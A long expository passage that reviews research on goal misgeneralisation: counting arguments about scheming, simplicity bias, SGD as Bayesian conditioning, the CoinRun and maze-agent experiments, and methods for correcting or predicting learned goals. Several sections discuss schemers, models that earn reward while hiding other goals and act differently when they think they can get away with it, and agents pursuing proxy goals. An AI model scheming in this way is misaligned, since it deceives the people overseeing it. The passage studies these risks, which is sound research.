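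If the agent in the ten-goal case understood its training and collected coins as a means to whichever goal it had, the training rewards would not make the coin goal more probable. All ten goals would fit the rewards, so P(C) would be 1 and the probability of the coin goal would stay at 0.10. CoinRun agents are far too simple for this, so the possibility matters only for much more capable systems.

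Carlsmith doubts the strict version of the argument because it treats every individual goal as equally likely. Even if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still choose a Mexican restaurant. Carlsmith also points out that training can quickly overcome a large imbalance in the number of goals. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, a ratio he made up, 100 gradient steps would be enough if each halved the set of possible goals. But a step can only favour one goal over another if something in training distinguishes them. Reaching the coin and reaching the right end earn identical rewards on the training levels, so those rewards never favour one goal over the other. Carlsmith still accepts what he calls a hazy version of the argument, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer justify taking the possibility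 seriously unless there is some reason to think training avoids it.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that get all the training examples right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong. If we judged by counting functions, we would expect the network to fail on new problems, but real networks do generalise to them.

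Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on other data, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain the failure. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to behave this way. These networks were near perfect on the training data and scored below 53% on the test, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained with ordinary gradient descent scored 98.5% on the same test, although the bad networks were often close by in parameter space.

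A uniform prior also depends on what one counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is picked. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it perpendicular to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random goal" is ambiguous in the same way, since it doesn't specify how the goal is picked. According to the post, counting still provides some evidence, but less of it the further the counted space is from how training really works.

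In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders of counting replied that one should count settings of the network's parameters rather than functions. Each simple function is produced by many more settings than a complex one, so this count predicts that networks will generalise. This saves the counting argument, but it means that goals no longer get equal weight. The addition example is also limited evidence about proxies, because its test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. On levels like those in training, an agent that runs right does as well as one whose goal is the coin, so passing such a test can rule out memorisation but can't show which goal the agent has.

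### Which goal is the simple one?

Counting parameter settings makes simpler goals more probable, because they leave more parameters free to vary. Suppose a network has 20 parameters, each either on or off. If running right requires particular values for 5 of them, the other 15 can take any value, which gives 2¹⁵ or 32,768 settings. If pursuing the coin requires particular values for 8, only 2¹² or 4,096 settings remain. Running right then has eight times the weight, close to the 9 to 1 ratio in the lopsided case, although it fixes only 3 fewer parameters.

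The claim that training favours simple goals can explain which goals a network learns only if "simple" means something other than "probable". Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the program needed to write out what a network does, which depends on the programming language, from the number of parameters the network uses to do it. He warns against calling a goal simple just because it seems probable, since the claim would then be true by definition and give no reason to expect one goal over another.

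The argument that simplicity favours proxy goals is strongest for small game-playing agents. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that "go to the end of the level" takes fewer neurons to encode than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". It also suggests that "collect shields and apples" is simpler than a goal that no longer includes shields once the monsters are gone. The paper presents both claims as guesses and reports no experiments.

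In another of their examples, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. It began by chopping whatever it found and later learned to chop only when more than six trees remained. Chopping everything was simpler but earned less reward, so training favoured the more complex rule. Going for the coin and going to the right end earn the same reward in training, so there the agent may learn whichever is simpler.

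In a large model, the comparison depends on what the model already represents. Carlsmith estimates that a trillion-parameter language model needs at most about a million parameters for a concept like honesty, assuming that it uses no more than 1% of its capacity for at least 10,000 such concepts. But the model will need concepts of honesty, helpfulness and reward to represent the world, whatever its goal is. A goal then adds only the complexity of directing behaviour at a concept the model already has. For a model trained on text about reinforcement learning, this removes one obstacle to pursuing reward itself.

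Carlsmith also tries to bound the remaining differences. A model with 2⁵⁰ concepts could label each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a goal that needs an average label takes at most 50 more parameters than the simplest possible goal, or one twenty-billionth of the model. He concludes that simplicity probably matters little here.

Whether that follows depends on why simplicity matters. If training favours simple goals because they free up parameters that can be used to get more reward, 50 parameters out of a trillion are negligible. But if training resembles picking at random among the parameter settings that fit, each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the probability of picking it, so 50 extra bits divide that probability by about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith distinguishes these two explanations and finds the one about spare parameters more convincing, but he does not rule out the other.

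If training very strongly favoured simple goals and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term one, an agent could learn that goal even though hydrogen had nothing to do with its training. Carlsmith doubts this and considers whether concepts that matter in training might be easier to turn into goals. That would favour some proxies, but also the intended task and reward itself, which are both prominent in training. He also notes that a schemer has to work out why earning reward serves its real goal, and that this reasoning may need extra parameters.

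Belrose and Pope go further, arguing that what we know about networks counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on subtle signs that it can get away with something. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Even if they are right, their argument doesn't make the intended goal more likely than a proxy, because an agent that follows a proxy such as always running right needs no sharp change of behaviour.

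### Does gradient descent act like conditioning?

The formula treats training as a filter on a fixed prior. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested a version of this idea for networks that sort images, film reviews and other data into two classes. Their prior was the probability that a network with random parameters computes a given function. If a function fits the training data, conditioning on that data divides its prior probability by the total prior probability of all functions that fit, as in the formula for R and C.

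They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each made no errors on the training data, then counted how often each pattern of answers on the test data appeared. They compared these frequencies with the probabilities that conditioning predicts, which they estimated with an approximation that works best for wide networks. The two matched closely, although the predicted probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Smaller differences remained, which varied with settings such as batch size and optimiser.

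Others have tested conditioning more literally, by drawing random parameters until a network fits the training data. Peleg and Hein used up to 32 training examples and found that networks drawn this way did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues used more data and a different method, and found that typical well-fitting networks often did as well or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They estimated how many parameter settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, for small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, the advantage of gradient descent generally shrank.

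Generalisation also depends on the network's shape. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that, for a simplified class of models, random drawing generalises better as networks get deeper, but not as they get wider. Conditioning is therefore a reasonable first approximation for some classifiers and a poor one for others.

None of this work used reinforcement learning or tested inputs unlike the training data. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a network generalises well depends on the choice of test inputs. Two methods could give the same results on ordinary test images, or ordinary CoinRun levels, and still differ in how often they produce agents whose goal is the coin.

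Reinforcement learning is more closely linked to conditioning in language models. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities, and Belrose and Pope note that training with this penalty amounts to Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep their original odds relative to each other, just as the coin and the right end did. This formula describes answers to the prompts used in training, but it doesn't determine which goal the model has or how it will respond to other prompts.

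Reinforcement learning also differs from conditioning in ways that could favour one goal over another. Conditioning gives the same result whatever order the data arrive in, but an agent's early behaviour determines which situations it visits and so which rewards it receives later. A commenter on *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suspected that the order in which agents learn things matters more than how many parameter settings each goal has. Suppose an agent learns to run to the right before it learns to recognise coins, and running to the right earns full reward on every level. If the training method subtracts the average past reward from each return, the difference soon shrinks to zero, and so do the updates. The agent then never learns to pursue the coin, even if most of the parameter settings that fit the training rewards would produce agents that do.

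## The CoinRun agents that ran right

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Both sides of the 2022 exchange could cite this result, because the agents kept doing something that had always earned reward in training, even though it no longer reliably did.

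### How often the agents missed the coin

An agent that runs to the right through a level will hit many coins by accident, so its coin count should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. They also tested a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It got the coin 55.50% of the time.

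Training therefore added less than four percentage points to what a program that ignored coins would have earned. With 50,000 levels, the gap is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent was simply better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

To allow for the agent's skill, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this, even when every training level had the coin at the end. The coin may therefore have attracted the agents a little, but far too weakly to stop them running past it.

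They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made misses much rarer, and larger shares reduced them further. One commenter on an early write-up read the chart as showing that 2% cut misses to about a third. This is surprising because an agent that always runs right loses less than 1% of the reward available in training if it misses four coins in ten on those levels, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did.

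### Telling a wrong goal from lost ability

An agent can also miss the coin because it can no longer play the game. In their slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this by changing the contrast of the picture that the agent sees. To separate the two failures formally, they compare two explanations of the path that an agent takes through the test environment. One is that the path came from an agent with a goal. The other is that it came from what they call a device, a fixed rule for reacting to whatever it observes. Each explanation gives the path, τ, a probability:

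p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η_agt(R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η_dev(d), summed over devices d

The two η terms are the prior probabilities of each goal or device, before anyone sees the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the test environment and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev for the paths it takes there. The same calculation gives a best guess at the goal, because some reward functions make the observed path much more probable than others do.

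Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where every accessible square was a possible goal and a device could react only to the square in front of it. They wrote the paths themselves to imitate different kinds of agent. One path went straight to where the goal used to be, and the calculated probability that an agent had produced it was 0.9999. For another, which wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. Both paths would earn low reward, so the researchers could not have distinguished them by reward alone.

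Armstrong and colleagues use a simpler definition, in which the agent behaves like a maximiser of some other reward function in both training and testing. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because any fixed behaviour maximises some reward function. Even an agent that froze in new levels would qualify. The comparison with devices is meant to exclude such cases.

However, the result of the calculation depends on which devices are on the list. A rule such as "move right, and jump if something is in the way" might describe much of what the CoinRun agents did without mentioning a goal. Nobody has run the calculation on these agents. Langosco and colleagues accept that it quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. The claim that the CoinRun agents' goal was to go right is a judgement based on watching them and on a few further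 tests.

### Cheese, gems and keys

The same team built a maze game in which the proxy was a place, rather than a direction as in CoinRun. A mouse earned reward for reaching cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the team moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and varied the size of the region. Agents trained with larger regions were more likely to go to the cheese, but they still used the location as a guide unless the region was quite large. This is less encouraging than the CoinRun result, because many of those training mazes already had the cheese away from the corner square.

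In a second maze game, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a random place, so location could not guide them. They then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases in which the red line was in the way. Colour evidently influenced these networks more than shape did. But a reward for reaching yellow lines doesn't determine whether a red line or a yellow gem should count. Going for the gem is an error only if the designers had lines in mind, whereas in CoinRun the reward function still rewarded reaching the coin wherever it was.

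In the third game, agents earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could do well by collecting every key it found. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

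Unlike the corner of the maze, keys were a means to the reward. They fit Langosco and colleagues' expectation that networks learn proxies that come up often on the way to the reward. The agents gave too much weight to collecting keys, which had been scarce in training, but they still opened chests along the way, so they hadn't simply swapped one goal for another.

### The actor and the critic

PPO, the training method in all these games, trains one network with two outputs, called the actor and the critic. The actor is the policy. The critic predicts the return from the current situation, and training strengthens or weakens an action depending on how the result compares with that prediction. The critic serves the same purpose as the running average in the two-action example, except that its prediction depends on the situation. It has no part in choosing actions after training.

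Langosco and colleagues tested the CoinRun critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. These predictions would have been accurate in training, when an agent at the end wall was always about to receive the reward.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. But the agents ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. This counts against another explanation of the original result, that the agents had learned to go to the wall. It also means that the actor and critic, which were parts of one network, had learned different proxies from the same rewards. So even if a critic had learned to value the coin,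 the actor might not go and get it.

### Inside a maze-solving network

The agents' goals might also vary from one situation to the next, as shard theory would predict. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project Turner supervised, tested this on one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese only in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. The test used thousands of mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the paths to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so neither "it goes to the corner" nor "it goes to the cheese" summarises its behaviour well.

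Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner from three distances: the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. Predictions using all three were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when it was nearer to the fork or the corner. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it.

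The effect of the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is surprising, because the mouse can't walk through walls and only the number of steps affects how soon it gets its reward. Mini and colleagues interpret this as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The evidence that this distance matters is thin. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy by only 0.7 points, and among 13 networks with different training regions, the distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The two networks with the smallest training regions didn't pursue cheese outside the top right at all.

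The team also examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers (activations) that roughly maps the maze. Eleven of the channels had high values where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced those channels' values with values from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. Raising a single value out of 32,768 was often enough to send the mouse to the matching part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also respond to it.

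Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. The channels could equally hold information about where the cheese is, which a later part of the network uses to decide where to go. A further experiment fits this reading. The researchers measured how the presence of cheese changed the activations, then subtracted that change while the mouse moved through the maze. The mouse mostly ignored the cheese, often behaving just as it did when there was none. Adding the change, which might have made the mouse go to the cheese more often, had no effect on its choices.

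The behaviour is the better evidence for several goals. A single reward function that values cheese more when the cheese is near the corner could also describe the mouse, but it would summarise choices already observed, and nobody would have written it down from the training rewards alone. In some mazes, the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner. Two competing attractions whose strength depends on the maze are a better starting point for predicting what the mouse will do than any one goal, though they leave about one choice in six unexplained.

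### What the case supports

These experiments support only half of the plausible-extrapolation argument. The agents competently pursued a natural extrapolation of the reward in levels they had never seen, but moving the coin was enough to make that extrapolation diverge from the real reward. The agents' 59% success rate doesn't support reward maximisation either, because a program that only moved right did almost as well.

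Those who agree with Turner can point out that a small change in which features accompanied reward changed the outcome. But both the coin and the right end accompanied every reward in the original levels, so this point is more useful for explaining the result than for predicting it beforehand. It is harder to predict from the details of training which proxy an agent will learn, a problem that a 2026 study of maze agents addresses.

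The experiments can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose tests in which the proxy and the reward would conflict. They also provide very little evidence about agents that pursue reward itself. The CoinRun network saw one frame at a time and had no memory. The episode ended as soon as it touched the coin, so it never had to act after receiving the reward, and it had no other way to raise its reward in the game.

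### Trying to correct the goal

Armstrong and colleagues, most of them outside researchers working with the company Aligned AI, tried to correct the goal without giving the agent any rewards from the new levels. Their method, concept extrapolation, searches for different reward functions that all fit the training rewards. The agent first trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved. The company's algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each.

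The agent was trained further on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function for rewards, and then got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels. A version that skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two functions got it in 65.42%, and the standard agent in 59.13%. The first agent also turned back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind. It is harder to tell whether this solves the problem, as Armstrong and colleagues claim. The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and they give no score for an agent trained with the real reward on such levels, which would show how many of those misses were due to a lack of skill. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it produced the two candidate functions. The method also needs access to the new kind of level before the agent is put to use, and it works only if the intended goal is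 among the candidates.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, instead changed how levels are chosen during training. Standard training optimises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, and that an agent can earn at most 1 per maze. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, but their theorem shows only that the failure is possible. Its likelihood depends on inductive bias, which they leave out.

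Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent is trained to minimise this worst-case regret. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary will choose those mazes until the mouse changes its behaviour.

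They prove that if training brings the agent's worst-case regret within some small amount ε of the lowest achievable, its average return on any new mix of the same levels is within ε of the best possible. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy plays every level perfectly, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The trained agent's regret is therefore at most ε on every level, and so is its average regret on any mix, including the one it meets after training.

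The guarantee doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance, but it does assume that the adversary can find or build every kind of level that the agent will meet later, including those that separate the goals. It also assumes that the reward is correct in all of these levels, even in rare cases the designers may never have thought about.

In practice, the methods only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested them on two cheese mazes and a version of keys and chests, varying the share of underlying levels that separated the proxy from the reward from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training kept producing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in keys and chests and in the maze with cheese in the corner. In the other maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked so well in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

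In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of training levels were separating levels, a share at which standard training failed. The best of these methods also edited levels to make new ones, and used a solver to calculate the highest possible return in each level. It succeeded in all three games at every share above zero. With no separating levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create some.

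Few real tasks come with such a solver. Without one, the methods estimated the best possible return from the highest the agent had ever achieved in that level. This estimate was too low in keys and chests, where the separating levels had few chests and the agent rarely did well in them by chance. The agent's estimated regret in those levels was therefore low, so the adversary passed over the levels that would have corrected it. The editing method then did worse than standard training. If no available level separates the goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as agents that recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do.

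## Predicting maze agents' goals from their training history

Once the CoinRun agents had run past the coin, it was easy to see that "go right" had been a possible goal. In a May 2026 study, Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's goals from a description of its training. They used mazes simple enough that they could repeat the experiment hundreds of times, changing which objects earned reward and in what order.

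### One object in training, two in the test

Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid in which each square is a wall with probability 0.2. The agent and a goal object start in random empty squares, so no location can become a proxy for the goal, as the top right corner did for the mouse. The goal is black, red or blue and has one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring), which makes 12 possible goals. The agent sees a picture of the whole maze and earns reward for reaching the goal.

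Some agents trained on a single goal throughout. Others kept their trained network and went through a second stage, usually with a different goal. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that wasn't the goal. The main analysis covers 108 agents, and an extended set has 298.

Each test maze held two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (circle and hollow diamond), which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and they used each pair as a test environment. In 253 of those pairs, neither object was a red cross, so the rewards an agent received when trained only on red crosses did not determine which object was better.

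Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that rates chess players from their wins and losses. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent picks object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Objects with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of 400 points gives a win rate of about 91%. Because an agent sometimes reaches neither object, "neither" is scored as a third player. If an agent reaches A in 60% of episodes, B in 20% and neither in 20%, then A beats both B and "neither" by 75 to 25, and B draws with "neither". The score for "neither" is set at zero, so a negative score means the agent mostly leaves that object alone. Most objects had negative scores, though agents trained on a wider range of features pursued more of the objects.

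To check that one score per object was enough, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it would prefer in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, ignoring near-ties. The training rewards would have allowed an agent to choose crosses over rings, rings over pluses and pluses over crosses, which no set of scores can fit. The agents' consistency must therefore come from how these networks generalise.

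The scores came from the same agent's other choices, so this figure doesn't measure how well training predicts behaviour. It also doesn't show that the network represents a goal, because an agent that just moved towards whatever looked most like its training object would have consistent scores too.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger found less regularity in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*. They looked for subtle features of a simple environment that influenced which goal an agent pursued. Their agents also pursued a mixture of possible goals, but the choice between goals was "often inexplicable". Brown and Young's scores describe how often an agent chooses each object, so they can be regular even if nobody can explain a particular choice.

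### Shape, colour and luck

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, but which feature mattered more depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the weakest influence of all, and agents trained on black goals went by shape instead. The walls were also black, which may have made black a poor way to spot the goal.

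In Langosco and colleagues' maze, by contrast, agents trained on a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of that maze. A network receives a picture as three colour channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow appears in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can find a yellow line through either one. When they replaced the red line in the test with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. These agents differed only in their random seed, which set their initial parameters and their training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that much of what looked like a preference for colour or shape came from agents' arbitrary reliance on one colour channel.

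Experiments on image classifiers don't show which feature a network will favour either. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tested whether a classifier matched an object to one with the same shape or one with the same colour. The classifier chose the shape match 68% of the time on one set of pictures and 97% on another. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) found that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images could differ greatly in accuracy on images with reversed brightness, which keep an object's shape but change its colours. I therefore expect the ranking of features to depend on the network and the pictures, even if some ranking usually exists.

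### What the first stage leaves behind

Agents in the second stage kept preferences from the first. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and had come to value crosses as well. To check whether this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a given feature with agents trained identically except that another feature replaced it. Agents that had met the feature in the first stage valued it much more, whether or not the two goals shared anything else.

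The first stage also affected what agents learned in the second. An agent that had trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red grew instead. When the two goals shared a feature, an agent was often much less likely to value the cross shape if it trained on the cross second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

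Like the imagined agent that learned to run to the right before it could recognise coins, an agent that already goes to red objects has little to gain from learning about crosses. The training curves fit this explanation. Rewards often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but for some agents they didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. If an animal already expects food after a light, and the experimenter adds a tone, the animal learns little about the tone.

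*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same effect in image classification. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly using one feature, those examples contribute little to the gradient, so the network may never learn the other features that would have worked.

Persistence may have a different explanation. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents tend to rely on early experience and ignore useful later evidence, and that periodically resetting part of the network improved performance. They attributed the bias to overfitting, but according to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), more recent work focuses on measurable causes such as neurons that have stopped responding. Brown and Young's result might occur even in a network that has no trouble learning. In a second stage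 without distractors, an agent that still likes blue diamonds never encounters one, so its old preference doesn't reduce its reward.

Training order can affect an agent's skill as well as its goals. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in sequence. Agents that began with parallel parking later did worse at diagonal and perpendicular parking than agents that learned the tasks in the reverse order. The parking agents lost competence, whereas the maze agents usually learned to reach their second goal and differed in what else they would pursue.

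### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. These are the latent variables, written w. An object is a list φ of ten ones and zeros, one for each colour and shape, with a one for each feature it has. Its value to the simulated agent is

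v = φ · Sw

S is the saliency matrix, a table that determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value the agent places on another. The simulation then runs in three steps.

1. At the start of training, all ten latent variables have the same value. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the simulated agent pursues it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v).
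2. For each stage of training, the program changes w in small steps that increase p + τh(p). The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. The second is the entropy of that chance, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), multiplied by a constant τ. It is largest when p is one half, so it stops the agent from becoming ever more certain. The second stage starts with the w that the first stage produced.
3. To predict a test, the program calculates the values of both objects, v_a and v_b. The probability of choosing the first is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for choosing neither.

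Without distractors, the simulated training in step 2 stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If it runs for long enough, the latent variables end up at

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] · Sᵀφ

Here v_old is the new goal's value when the stage begins, so training only adds what is missing. Of all the settings of w that would give the goal its full value, the resulting w is the closest to where the agent started. The agent therefore keeps its old preferences unless learning the new goal requires changing them.

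As an example with made-up numbers, suppose S has a 1 for red, a 2 for cross and zeros elsewhere, τ is 0.5, and the latent variables start at 0. Training on a red cross continues until its value reaches 1/0.5, or 2. The latent variable for cross grows twice as fast as the one for red, and each unit of it counts twice as much towards the value. Cross therefore ends up with four times the value of red, or 1.6 compared with 0.4. If the agent is then offered a blue cross and a red ring, it picks the cross with probability 0.67, the ring with probability 0.20 and neither with probability 0.13.

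Diamond, like red, has a 1 in the matrix. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, the object already has a value of 1 because it is red. The remaining 1 splits four to one, adding 0.8 to cross and 0.2 to red.

| Training (illustrative) | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
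| Red diamond only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The agents in the first and third rows finished training with the same reward function. Both give a red cross a total value of 2, so they would be equally likely to reach the goal in the mazes they last trained on. But the first agent prefers a blue cross to a red ring, while the third has the opposite preference. The example also reproduces the effect of training order, since the third agent prefers a blue diamond to a blue cross and the fourth prefers the cross. If the two goals had no feature in common, this simple version would give the same values in either order.

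### How well the predictions hold up

The real method fits 57 numbers, which all the agents share: 55 entries in the saliency matrix, τ, and the starting value of the latent variables. Brown and Young chose the numbers that made the simulated choices match the observed ones, then tested the method on agents they had left out of the fitting. The table gives the prediction error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted choices, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

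| Prediction method | Held-out agents of all kinds | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

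The middle column shows the most impressive result. The method was fitted only to agents with one stage of training, yet its error on agents with two stages was half that of blind guessing. Predictions based only on the last stage had a much larger error, so an agent's final reward function lacks much of the information needed to predict its choices.

When Brown and Young fitted the method to all the agents, it identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again ignoring near-ties. This slightly overstates its accuracy because the comparison includes "neither" as an outcome. If an agent reaches one object in 3% of episodes and the other in 1%, the pair looks like a near-tie and is excluded. Leaving out "neither" turns those figures into 75% and 25%, so the pair counts. Measured this way, accuracy was 79.03%. This is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 89.73% from the Elo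 scores, which also predicted choices between two objects.

The method captures the effect of training order poorly. Ignoring order barely raised the prediction error for agents of all kinds, although order had a visible effect on agents whose goals shared a feature. Brown and Young conclude that order explains a fairly small part of the variation in preferences and that their model may not yet describe it properly. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. An agent that liked red crosses but neither red rings nor blue crosses would violate that assumption.

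These results help clarify what "plausible" means in the 2022 argument. "Go to crosses" and "go to red things" are both natural ways to extend a reward for red crosses, and the fitted matrix estimates how strongly each attracts this kind of network. The strength of cross is 8.9, compared with 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond, which matches the red-cross agent's preference for shape and the red-diamond agent's preference for colour. So the agents extend their rewards in a regular way, but someone who knew only the rewards could not have worked out those strengths. Brown and Young estimated them from how other agents behaved in the same 276 test environments, so the method predicts what a new agent will do in a test already run on others. It couldn't predict how agents would treat a colour or shape that none of them had encountered.

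Each training history also had only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that their many similar histories serve much the same purpose as repeated runs, which is reasonable for averages but less reassuring about any single agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, varying only the seed, and exactly one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Nobody could have identified that agent from a description of its training that left out the seed.

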